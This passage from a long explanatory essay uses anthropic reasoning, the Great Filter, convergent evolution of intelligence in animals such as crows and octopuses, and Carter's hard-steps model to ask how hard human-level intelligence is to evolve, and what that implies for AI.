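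Grace (2010) argues in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* that this is bad news for humanity, because if it was easier to get this far, it must be harder to go further. She finds that SIA and Neal's method both increase the barriers we should expect ahead of us. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she adds that SSA generally does too, but only for barriers between stages that the reference class includes. Neal's own estimate is less pessimistic than the Doomsday Argument. With *V* = 10, the average value of one factor in a civilisation's ability to survive and spread falls from 0.111 to 0.089.

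SIA cancels the Doomsday Argument but supports Grace's argument, because the two involve different uncertainties. In the Doomsday Argument, we know roughly how many people have lived so far and are unsure only about the future. In Grace's argument about the Great Filter, we are also unsure how many civilisations have reached our stage, and SIA makes it more likely that many have.

Shulman and Bostrom also report Grace's inference that if obstacles to interstellar travel explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations, we should be less confident that AI powerful enough to cross space is possible, because advanced AI should be better than humans at overcoming those obstacles.

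Without SIA, our failure to see other civilizations is much weaker evidence of danger ahead. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites work by Sandberg and colleagues that puts the uncertainty about how often life begins at over 200 orders of magnitude. That much uncertainty makes an early filter quite likely a priori, so we don't need a late one to explain why we see nobody.

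### Simulated observers

Under SIA, we count everyone who has our experiences, including anyone living in a computer simulation. If simulated brains can be conscious, a single advanced civilisation might run far more observers like us than evolution ever produced. Shulman and Bostrom argue that, under SIA, even a small initial suspicion that we live in a simulation would then become near-certainty.

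This changes which hypotheses SIA favours. It now favours those in which intelligence evolves often enough for advanced civilisations to take over most of the resources suitable for computing, but evolving more often than that adds few simulated observers. Late filters lose their advantage, because civilisations that destroy themselves run no simulations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which models civilisations that expand through space, finds that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of beings like us. Human-level AI also becomes more likely, because it would make large simulated populations easier to create.

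Under SIA, Hard Intelligence remains extremely improbable throughout. The conclusions about our future are much less stable, because they reverse if we change an assumption about computers that nobody can yet test.

### Yudkowsky's correction

Yudkowsky asks how far this bias undermines his argument that human evolution is evidence of high returns to intelligence. He imagines lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes 10 or 100 hours on average. Nearly all of them fail. The few who succeed open their locks at times scattered across the five hours, and the harder locks do not take them noticeably longer. On planets lucky enough to produce intelligence, extremely improbable steps should likewise be spread across the planet's history.

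He concludes that the few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* are too short to plausibly include such a step. Even in the roughly 50 million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans, one is unlikely, though not impossible. The lucky step could more easily have come earlier, for example between spider-level and lizard-level abilities. If so, the path from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans was about as smooth as it looks, and the fossil evidence needs little correction.

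Shulman and Bostrom use the same kind of reasoning but conclude only that there was at most one improbable step after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The difference matters because a civilisation may appear soon after the last improbable step on its planet, however long that step took to happen. If many lineages could have entered the human niche over hundreds of millions of years and only one did, the wait was long even though brains then grew quickly. Yudkowsky's correction is therefore better evidence that returns to intelligence were high once our ancestors had entered the niche than that animals often enter it.

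He also argues that a step that was nearly impossible for evolution need not stop engineers. People easily make freely rotating wheels, which evolution has hardly ever produced. Even if some step in the evolution of mice had cut the number of planets with mice by a factor of 10^50, engineers might manage that step without difficulty, or copy the solution from living mice.

If such a step held up AI, Yudkowsky would expect many different systems to get stuck at about the same point, below the general intelligence of a mouse. The first system to get past it might improve very quickly, because the rest of the way to human level would be no harder than it looks. He had little confidence in these predictions when he wrote in 2013, and he saw no particular sign that AI was stuck at such a point.

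## How often complex cognition evolved independently

Someone who reasons with SSA can still learn from traits that our existence did not require, such as intelligence in animals outside our ancestry. We could have evolved on a planet without clever crows or octopuses.

Suppose that ten lineages on each planet have a chance of evolving flexible problem-solving, and that observers come from one of them. We have to leave that lineage out of the count. If each of the other nine had a 0.1% chance of success, at least three would succeed on only about one planet in 12 million. If each had a 30% chance, at least three would succeed on 54% of planets. Observers who found three other lineages that had succeeded would therefore have strong reason to prefer the 30% figure. This calculation treats the nine lineages as independent, but real lineages share a planet and many of their genes.

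### Clever animals on distant branches

Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with octopuses to at least 560 million years ago, with crows to about 300 million, and with elephants to about 100 million. The large or complex brains of these animals evolved much later.

| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | When large or complex brains appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | At least 560 million years ago | Probably within the last 250 million years |
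| Parrots | About 300 million years ago | Probably 40–30 million years ago |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Probably within the last 15 million years |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | From about 30 million years ago |
| Whales and dolphins | About 90 million years ago | About 35 million years ago, and again 20–15 million years ago |

Fossils support the late dates for elephants and whales. *Moeritherium*, a relative of elephants that lived about 35 million years ago, had an encephalization quotient of about 0.2, compared with 1.3 for the African elephant. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos had a quotient of about 0.5, while some living dolphins have quotients of 4 to 5. The dates for octopuses are much less certain because soft bodies rarely fossilise.

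Octopuses are our most distant relatives in the table. The ancestor we share with them was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. One species carries coconut shell halves across the sea floor to use later as a shelter. Cuttlefish will pass up food to wait for one they prefer. It is less clear whether octopuses learn from one another. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses copied which of two coloured balls a trained octopus attacked, but critics doubted that this was learning by observation.

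New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and leaves to catch insects, and the designs vary from place to place. Goffin's cockatoos, which are parrots, make several kinds of tool and use them one after another. A captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later saw wild-caught New Caledonian crows bend twigs while making ordinary tools, so Betty may have applied a habit instead of working out a new solution. Researchers also disagree about whether ravens plan. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens would choose a tool and save it for later, but Johan Lind showed in simulations that an animal could do this by learning to associate the tool with food, without imagining the future.

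Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that compares elephants with great apes because of the elephants' tool use, sense of number, empathy and success in the mirror test, in which an animal has to notice a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror. In the best-known study, only one of three elephants touched the mark. Results in birds have also been inconsistent. Helmut Prior and colleagues reported in 2008 that magpies passed, but Manuel Soler and colleagues found no evidence of self-recognition when they repeated the experiment in 2020. Elephants did badly in another test, MacLean and colleagues' container task.

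Some bottlenose dolphins in Australia carry sponges on their snouts while they search the seabed for food, a habit that calves learn from their mothers. Different groups of killer whales have their own calls and hunting methods. These behaviors are good evidence of social learning, but researchers can rarely run controlled experiments on wild whales to find out how they solve problems.

The table leaves out monkeys and apes because they are more closely related to us, though some of them also evolved large brains separately. Capuchins, which crack nuts with stones, are American monkeys, whose ancestors split from ours more than 36 million years ago. If we count American monkeys, the monkeys of Africa and Asia, and apes as three more cases, complex cognition has evolved independently at least eight times.

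Dornhaus would count many more independent origins. Biologists have repeatedly proposed that a particular skill, such as tool use or symbolic communication, is unique to humans, and then found it in other animals. Some of these skills occur even in insects and spiders. But she warns that having one cognitive skill poorly predicts having others, so a striking success in one test is weak evidence of general intelligence. Several of the most famous results above may have simpler explanations than their discoverers thought. The argument from convergence can still hold, because it needs only flexible learning and problem-solving in several distant lineages, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on any one test.

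### How bird and mammal forebrains develop

Crows and apes might have similar abilities because they inherited the same brain circuits from a common ancestor, or because each lineage evolved its own. These circuits are in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. The mammalian pallium is mostly layered cortex, while the bird pallium has clusters of neurons instead of layers. Biologists have long disagreed about which parts of the bird and mammalian pallium correspond, and *Science* published new evidence in February 2025.

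*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the cell types in the chicken pallium and compares them with those of mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen activity in other neurons, with mice and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, are still similar in and around the hippocampus but have diverged in the rest of the pallium.

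Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, traced how the circuits that process sight and sound form in the embryos of chicks, mice and geckos. These circuits have similar functions in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. The researchers think the circuits evolved separately and converged, because we would expect circuits inherited from a common ancestor to form in more similar ways.

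The University of the Basque Country's press release *birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* states the same conclusion more strongly. The circuits probably did evolve separately, but they are made partly of neuron types that birds and mammals both inherited. The experiments also compared chickens with mice, neither of which is especially intelligent, so they provide evidence about the basic plans from which crow and ape brains evolved, but much weaker evidence about what changed when crows and apes became more intelligent.

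### What follows from convergence

Shulman and Bostrom reason that the probability that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of each way it could be hard. If clever animals evolved independently several times from a wormlike ancestor, we can rule out an extremely hard step between simple nervous systems and the abilities of crows and elephants, which should lower the total.

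How far it falls depends on where we expected the difficulty to be. In the example below, someone thinks there is at most one extremely hard step, then learns that it can't be in the second row.

| Where the extremely hard step lies | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Before simple nervous systems | 20% | 25% |
| Between simple nervous systems and crows or elephants | 20% | 0% |
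| Between crows or elephants and humans | 20% | 25% |
| Nowhere | 40% | 50% |

The probability that there is no extremely hard step rises only from 40% to 50%, but the probability of one anywhere after the first nervous systems falls from 40% to 25%. Shulman and Bostrom care more about the second change because they think the evolutionary steps most relevant to designing AI probably came after nervous systems.

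Assigning zero to that row of the table is overconfident, since we could be wrong to rule it out. The argument also leaves open what the clever lineages inherited and whether their kinds of brain could ever reach human level.

#### Luck in the shared ancestor

All these lineages descend from animals that already had neurons. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of those animals might have been both essential to later intelligence and extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. They compare it with eyes, the standard example of convergence. Eyes evolved in many lineages and have very different anatomies, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share regulatory genes such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had.

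If clever animals all owe their intelligence to the same lucky inherited feature, that feature must be at least 560 million years old, because the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least that long ago. The inhibitory neurons that birds share with mammals could be that feature only if they, or something that did the same job, were already present in this wormlike ancestor, which may not have had a brain. Luck at such an early stage would be consistent with everything we know about clever animals. It would make intelligence rare on other planets, but it would also mean that once the right kind of neuron existed, ordinary selection could produce a brain like a crow's.

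Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, though some biologists think that comb jellies, which are simple marine animals, evolved theirs separately. If so, neurons are probably not extremely hard to evolve. But comb jellies aren't intelligent, so we can't infer from their neurons whether most nervous systems could support intelligence.

#### Designs that cannot be extended

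A crow might behave like an ape but have a brain that could never be improved to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare such a brain to a chess program, which can beat any human at chess but can't easily be adapted to do anything else. If octopus or crow brains are like this, their evolution is weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve a brain like ours. Lind's simulations raise this concern for ravens, since a simple learning process might account for what looked like planning.

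An early design could even prevent a better one from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve easily but that few kinds can be extended to human-level intelligence. If the first kind to appear took over the niches that nervous systems make possible, most planets would be left with one that can't be extended that far.

The more an animal's brain differs from ours, the less likely it is that both inherited the same lucky traits from a common ancestor, but the more we should doubt that its design could be extended as ours was. Octopuses are therefore the best evidence against luck in a recent ancestor but the worst evidence about the route to human intelligence. The reverse is true of monkeys. Birds are perhaps the most informative, because their brain circuits differ from ours but they match apes in several tests. Since at least two designs reached this level, it is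 less likely that only one could go further, although no bird has done so.

#### A hard last stretch

We can't use convergence to tell whether human intelligence is hard to evolve from intelligence like that of crows or elephants, because only our lineage has done it. Neanderthals don't count as a second case, since they inherited most of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with us. According to Shulman, one of the main possibilities the evidence leaves open is that there is a hard step between the abilities of monkeys, crows or octopuses and those of humans.

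The last stretch may have been extremely hard. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations, cumulative culture rarely began unless copying was already very accurate. A lineage could have a large brain, tools and a rich social life and still never copy accurately enough. The best evidence against an extremely hard last stretch is the speed of human evolution.

### Why there is only one technological species

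Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement in cognition had taken more selection than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader. On that assumption, getting from a simple protolanguage to full grammar should have been much harder than evolving the protolanguage, so chimpanzees should have had time to evolve a protolanguage while human ancestors were developing grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species have without any of them taking over the "poison niche". He takes the dominance of a single species in the cognitive niche as evidence that returns did not fall sharply.

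He also compares species with countries. A country that falls behind can import technology, so poorer economies often grow faster than richer ones. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so any advantage our ancestors gained stayed in the human lineage.

The argument works only if selection on intelligence was about equally strong in both lineages. If ability rose only with the square root of the total selection on it, a lineage with nine times as much selection as another would still be three times as able. Yudkowsky himself thinks selection on the brain became far stronger in human ancestors, perhaps because they increasingly competed through what their brains could do. Chimpanzees may have been in a niche where a protolanguage brought little benefit. If so, we would not expect them to catch up under any curve of returns.

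Shulman and Bostrom offer preemption as another explanation. Humans have driven many species to extinction, possibly including all their closest relatives, and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually prevents others from evolving, most civilisations will be alone on their planets, however easily intelligence evolves. The first intelligent species might not prevent others from evolving if it could not build anything. But apart from whales and dolphins, most of the clever animals Shulman and Bostrom discuss have arms, trunks or beaks that can handle tools.

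Preemption explains why humans have no close competitors today better than it explains why chimpanzees made so little progress over the past six million years. Yudkowsky's "nearly even competitors" did exist, at least among our close relatives. A hundred thousand years ago, large-brained Neanderthals and several other human species were alive, and their disappearance makes our lead look larger than it was for most of human evolution. However, humans have been widespread and powerful for much too short a time to explain chimpanzees' slow progress. Early human ancestors would have had to keep chimpanzees out of the cognitive niche long before human technology amounted to much.

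The best way to distinguish between the two explanations is to look at places and times that humans could not have affected. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver points to the continents and large islands isolated for tens of millions of years. Monkeys lived in South America for more than 30 million years before people arrived. New Zealand had clever parrots and no people until about 750 years ago. None of these places produced a technological species, and preemption can't be the reason. Either few lineages enter the niche that humans entered, or those that do usually need more time than is available to become technological.

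Yudkowsky makes a slightly different claim from either of these, that returns stayed high for a lineage that had already entered the niche. To test that, we would need to know how much selection acted on cognition at each stage of human evolution. If returns did not fall, equal amounts of selection should have brought at least equal gains in ability. If returns fell but selection grew stronger, each further gain of the same size should have needed more selection than the last. We can't distinguish these cases from brain growth alone, because it depends on both returns and selection. A second lineage that entered the cognitive niche without descending from ours or having contact with humans would be even better evidence, but nobody has found one.

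### Is human-like intelligence a predictable outcome?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is the best-known defender of the view that something like a human was close to inevitable once complex animals existed. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases in which evolution arrived at similar results from different starting points, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. He argued that most biological problems have only a few solutions that work well, so lineages keep evolving them. He thought, however, that the origin of life itself might be so rare that we are alone.

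Lineweaver rejects this, arguing that much of the supposed convergence is between animals that inherited the same equipment for building brains, and that a feature found in only one species is by definition not convergent. He has also cited octopuses, whose lineage separated from ours long ago and has still not produced a civilisation. This evidence is weak because octopuses probably became intelligent only long after that separation, so they have had much less time than he assumes. His evidence from isolated continents is stronger because it includes monkeys and parrots that were already intelligent.

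In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell accepts part of each view. He thinks that minds able to perceive the world and act flexibly in it evolve repeatedly, but he expects cumulative culture to be rare even on planets with complex brains and social animals. The table of clever lineages fits his position well, with several entries for tool use and social learning and none for cumulative culture, although the varied tools of New Caledonian crows suggest a modest version of it.

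Dornhaus likewise expects problem-solvers to be common wherever complex life exists, and human-like intelligence to be rare. She supposes that every living species had a chance to evolve such intelligence and, from one success among roughly 10 million species, estimates a probability of one in 10 million. She acknowledges that this figure is weak. If the first intelligent species prevents any others from evolving, Earth had only one chance, and the success rate would be 100%. Species are also poor units to count, because a thousand kinds of beetle are nothing like a thousand separate chances at civilisation. She agrees that only sufficiently distinct lineages should count.

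She argues more persuasively that we can't predict which niches will exist. A niche depends largely on other species, and these depend on accidents of history. We may be able to explain afterwards why a way of life rewarded intelligence, but nobody could have predicted that way of life from a planet's climate or chemistry. If human intelligence arose through sexual selection, as she suspects, it would be even harder to predict. She also attributes our effect on the planet mainly to domesticated plants and animals, and then to cooperation and culture, so a species could be as clever as we are and never build a civilisation.

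Conway Morris could reply that an outcome may be predictable even when the route to it isn't, if enough lineages have the chance to reach it. So far, few have had that chance. Suppose the seven clever lineages other than the apes have each spent an average of 20 million years at roughly their present level. That adds up to 140 million years without a technological species. If each lineage produced one every 47 million years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, even though the seven together would produce one about every seven million years. We would also expect to see none if the true rate were a billion times lower.

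## Inferences from how late humans appeared

We can't tell from a count of clever lineages whether human-level intelligence is rare or nearly impossible, but we might be able to tell from how late humans appeared. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it unfit for complex life in about 1.1 billion years. Humans therefore appeared after about 80% of the available time had passed. Several researchers have concluded from this that intelligent life is very rare, even on planets like ours.

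### Carter's argument

*The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) compares how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers, if nothing cut it short, with how long a star keeps its planets habitable. The first depends on the complexity of living things and the second on the weakness of gravity, so there is no evident reason for them to be similar.

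If evolution typically needed much less time to produce observers than the star allows, we would expect to live on a young planet. Carter rejected this possibility because he could think of no reason for our arrival to have been so delayed. If the two times were about equal, our late arrival would be unsurprising, but two unrelated quantities would have to match by coincidence. The remaining possibility is that evolution typically needs far more time than the star allows. Most planets then never produce observers. On the few that do, observers must appear before the star becomes too hot, but there is no reason to expect them especially early, so they should usually appear after much of their planet's habitable period has passed.

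To see how much of this comes from the evidence, suppose that intelligence depends on a single random event, and that we look only at planets where that event happens within 5.6 billion years. The table shows how often the event would take at least 4.5 billion years, as it did on Earth.

| Average waiting time if nothing cut it short | Chance of arriving as late as we did |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion years | About 3 × 10^−20 |
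| 1 billion years | 0.7% |
| 5 billion years | 12% |
| 100 billion years | 19% |
| 1 million billion years | 20% |

Our late arrival is strong evidence against the first row and fairly strong evidence against the second. It hardly distinguishes between the other three rows. Carter argues against the third row on the grounds that such a match would be a coincidence, which is a judgement about what was plausible beforehand.

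The table also includes only the planets that succeed, as someone using SSA would. Someone using SIA would also consider the share of planets that succeed, which is 67% in the third row and about one in 180,000 in the last, and would strongly favour the third row. So Carter's conclusion depends on how we reason about observers as well as on dates.

Natural selection is fast enough to have produced humans much sooner. Carter estimated that evolution on Earth took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if strong selection had always pushed towards the present outcome. He attributed the delay to selection favouring whatever is useful at the time, in niches that keep changing. Eyes evolve readily because even a crude light detector helps almost any animal, whereas flight has evolved only a few times because rudimentary wings are usually a burden. Intelligence, like flight, might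 be slow to evolve because the first steps towards it are useful in few niches, even if brains can grow quickly in those niches.

### The hard-steps model

Carter proposed that evolution has to complete a series of essential steps before observers appear. A step is hard if its average waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. Easy steps happen on almost every suitable planet, so they barely affect the odds of observers appearing.

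Suppose that a hard step has a small constant chance λ of happening in each billion years. Over a habitable period of *T* billion years, its chance of happening is about λ*T*, and it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the period. With *n* such steps, the chance that all of them happen in the right order is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × *T*ⁿ/*n*!

We divide by *n*! (the number of possible orders) because the steps must occur in one particular order. If there are three hard steps, and each takes 100 times the habitable period on average, all three will occur in time on only about one planet in six million. Doubling the habitable period would make this eight times as likely.

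On planets that finish within *T*, the chance of having finished by some earlier time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ,

and the average time left at the end is *T*/(*n* + 1). The λs have cancelled out, so neither result depends on how hard the steps are, provided that all of them are hard. The table uses *t* = 4.5 and compares the current estimate of Earth's habitable period with the 10 billion years that Carter assumed in 1983.

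| Hard steps | Average time left, *T* = 5.6 | Chance of finishing by 4.5, *T* = 5.6 | Chance of finishing by 4.5, *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 1.4 billion years | 52% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 22% | 0.4% |

The more hard steps evolution needed to produce humans, the closer to the end of Earth's habitable period we would expect humans to appear. The habitable time remaining therefore limits how many hard steps there could have been. With 100 hard steps, the chance of humans appearing as early as they did would be about 3 × 10^−10, even with the shorter habitable period.

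*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same mathematics describes cancer. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, each of which would take much longer than a lifetime on average. Almost no cell acquires them all, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, so about 40% of people develop cancer. Medical researchers can check the power law against many patients, whereas we know of only one planet with a civilisation.

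### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

Robin Hanson's 1998 essay *The Great Filter* contains an earlier counterpart to Yudkowsky's lockpickers. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the burglar succeeds, the first two locks take about their usual time and the third takes an average of 0.20 hours. The fourth and fifth each average 0.24 hours, although the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth, and an average of 0.24 hours is left over.

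A burglar who spends too long on one lock runs out of time for the rest, so the successes include only attempts in which the two hardest locks both happened to open quickly. When every step is hard, the completion times are like *n* points placed at random on a line, dividing the line into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length.

We therefore can't tell how hard a step was from how long it took. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, which many people take as a sign that life starts easily. But Hanson (1998) argues in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that if several hard steps had to follow, only planets where life began early would have observers.

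The result also holds when there is more than one possible route to intelligence. *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the mathematician David Aldous extended it to branching paths, in which several processes compete at each stage and the first to succeed determines what can happen next. But Aldous warned against relying too much on simple models.

### How many hard steps?

Carter found that 10 billion years left room for only one or two hard steps. This surprised him, because the fossil record seemed to show steady progress through dozens of important innovations. He suggested that the Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun burns out, or that most of the innovations might have been unnecessary. For example, civilisation might have arisen among egg-laying animals, in which case the placenta was not an essential step.

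Carter preferred the second explanation at the time, but later climate research supported the first. Watson (2008) estimated that complex life has about another billion years left, and his best guess was four hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) raised his estimate to between four and eight, and matched six steps to the fossil record. The table compares his dates with the model's averages for *T* = 5.6.

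| Proposed hard step | Age of the Earth (billion years) | Average age in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Too early to date | 0.8 |
| Cyanobacteria, which release oxygen | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.0–2.7 | 2.4 |
| Sexual reproduction | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Animals | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Human civilisation | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Carter chose his events from a long list, and other researchers have chosen differently, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. The model also predicts equal gaps only on average. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines five popular candidates (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans) and puts the shortest gap between them at 0.5–0.6 billion years. If five steps fell at random within 5.6 billion years, the shortest of the four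 gaps between them would average only 0.23 billion years, and all four would be at least 0.5 billion years long about 11% of the time. The record is therefore somewhat more regular than the model predicts, perhaps because people choose well-spaced candidates.

The number of steps is uncertain even if the model is right. Hanson and colleagues estimated it from two periods, the 1.1 billion habitable years Earth has left and the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared. The first suggests about 4 steps and the second about 12. They settled on a middle estimate of at least 6, but a single gap is a very imprecise guide to the average gap between steps. The time left is also uncertain, and Mills and colleagues give estimates from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. With 1.9 billion years left, the chance of finishing seven hard steps as early as we did would fall from 22% to 9%, and two or three steps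 would fit best.

### The last stretch to human intelligence

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, within the most recent 0.1% or so of the Earth's habitable period. If the last hard step has only just happened, the earlier ones should be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them also fell within the last six million years is about 0.3% if there were three hard steps in total, and 0.8% if there were seven. This is why Shulman and Bostrom allow at most one hard step since the split.

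A single hard step in that period fits the model easily, because the wait for it began when the previous step was complete. If the previous step was the origin of animals, the wait lasted about 600 million years. The timing is therefore compatible with an extremely unlikely change in early human ancestors, such as the start of very accurate copying, but it is equally compatible with no hard step after the first animals.

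Under the model, a whole series of such changes on the way from ape to human is improbable. If the model is correct, human ancestors made most of their progress through changes that selection could produce fairly reliably once the conditions were right. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that returns stayed high within the human niche, but it doesn't show how high they were.

The limit of one step depends on a lineage keeping what it has gained and being able to wait indefinitely for the next step. If apes that had taken one hard step usually died out within about three million years unless they took another, the two steps would be only about three million years apart on the very few planets where both happened. Human relatives did die out repeatedly, so the argument has a serious gap. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*,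 extend Carter's model to include dead ends and catastrophes that undo earlier steps.

Some unlikely events also wouldn't have delayed the appearance of humans. Hanson and colleagues distinguish hard steps, which evolution can keep attempting, from "try-once" steps, which immediately succeed or fail for good. If a small founding population of early humans had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a drought, its survival would have taken no longer than the drought itself. We therefore can't infer from the date humans appeared how many such events there were.

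### What Bayesian estimates add

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) combines the dates of several major transitions with priors intended to be uninformative. It concludes that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The opposite conclusion would require very conservative priors, evidence that the transitions happened much earlier or more than once, or another explanation for the long delays.

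Someone who began by thinking the five rows of this section's first table equally likely would end up giving the last two a combined probability of about 75%. But the dates would barely help them decide between 100 billion years and a million billion years. Once the waiting time is well above the Earth's lifetime, our estimate of how far above depends almost entirely on our prior. The claim of "many orders of magnitude" is therefore much less secure than the conclusion that the waits were long.

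Inference's *A Lonely Universe* questions a different assumption, that intelligent life elsewhere must go through transitions like ours. If there are many other routes to intelligence, it need not be rare, even if each step on our route is extremely unlikely.

The astronomer David Kipping reached a more cautious result in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). He modelled the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligence as random events with unknown rates. His prior favoured neither success nor failure, but gave extra weight to the possibilities that nearly all Earth-like planets succeed or nearly all fail. The earliest widely accepted fossils favoured a fast origin of life over a slow one by a factor of at least 2.8, and more disputed chemical traces raised this to 8.7. The odds that intelligence is rare were only 3 to 2, which suggests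 that a single date provides little evidence.

### Are humans early in the universe?

We arrived late in the Earth's habitable period, but we may be very early in the history of the universe. Stars much smaller than the Sun can last for trillions of years, and the chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps grows as *T*ⁿ, where *T* is how long it stays habitable. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. We would then expect most civilisations to appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years.

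One proposed explanation for why humans appeared so early is that species like ours could not appear much later. "Grabby" civilisations would expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. If such civilisations will soon fill the universe, a species like ours can appear only before they arrive.

Their model has three parameters. The first is the number of hard steps, which they take to be about six and which determines how steeply the rate of new civilisations rises over time. The second is the overall rate, which they estimate from today's date by assuming that we live at a typical time for a grabby civilisation to begin. The third is how fast these civilisations expand, which they estimate from the empty sky. We would probably see the large regions that a slowly spreading civilisation had already changed, but we would be unlikely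 to see one spreading at close to the speed of light until shortly before it reached us.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that we might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Civilisations that do not expand could be much more common, but we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 goes on to expand.

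This explanation is unnecessary if planets around small stars are poor homes for complex life, as many astronomers suspect. Such planets may lose their atmospheres or be hit by violent flares, for example. Hanson and colleagues object that these theories depend on advanced life arising only in conditions much like the Earth's, and that life on ocean worlds might avoid most of the dangers. Nobody knows whether an ocean world could produce a technological species, so the puzzle of our early arrival may not be real. The calculation also relies on the power law, which would be unjustified if there were no hard steps.

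### Did the environment set the timetable?

Mills and colleagues, all Earth scientists or astronomers, argue that there may have been no hard steps. They think Carter dismissed the first of his three possibilities too quickly because he could think of no reason for our arrival to have been delayed. Geologists can offer many reasons, since the Earth could not have supported humans for most of its history.

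Their main example is oxygen. The early atmosphere had almost none, and the amount rose in stages over billions of years.

| What needs the oxygen | Amount needed, relative to today | When the air reliably contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | About 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | About 88% | At about the same time |

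On this account, humans could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. If that period began 400 million years ago and will last another 1.1 billion years, we arrived after only 27% of it, which isn't late. The hard-steps formula then gives a 27% chance of our arriving this early if there was one hard step, 7% if there were two and 2% if there were three. There were quite possibly no hard steps.

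People usually regard the proposed hard steps as improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this apparent uniqueness. The first is that a step happened several times but most of the evidence disappeared. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago. We know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If they had evolved a billion years earlier and then died out, we would probably never have found out.

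The other explanation is that the first lineage to take a step prevented others from following. It might have filled the niche, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest humans have done, or destroyed the conditions that made the step possible. For instance, life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and then filled the air with it.

These explanations make it much harder to infer improbability from uniqueness, but the evidence that the environment controlled the timing is uneven. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Oxygen also can't explain the timing of life and photosynthesis, the first two candidates, since both began without it. Mills and colleagues suggest that photosynthesis may not have been possible until the oceans cooled below about 70°C, but many climate models put the early oceans at 40°C or less.

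Low oxygen also can't explain the most recent part of the delay. The air has had enough oxygen for humans for about 400 million years, and animals with fairly complex brains lived on land for most of that time. Something else must have delayed a technological species, whether a hard step, a series of slow but reliable changes, or another condition in the environment. Mills and colleagues, like Dornhaus, point out that other species have supposedly unique human traits, but so far only one lineage has combined them into a civilisation.

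### Replies and tests

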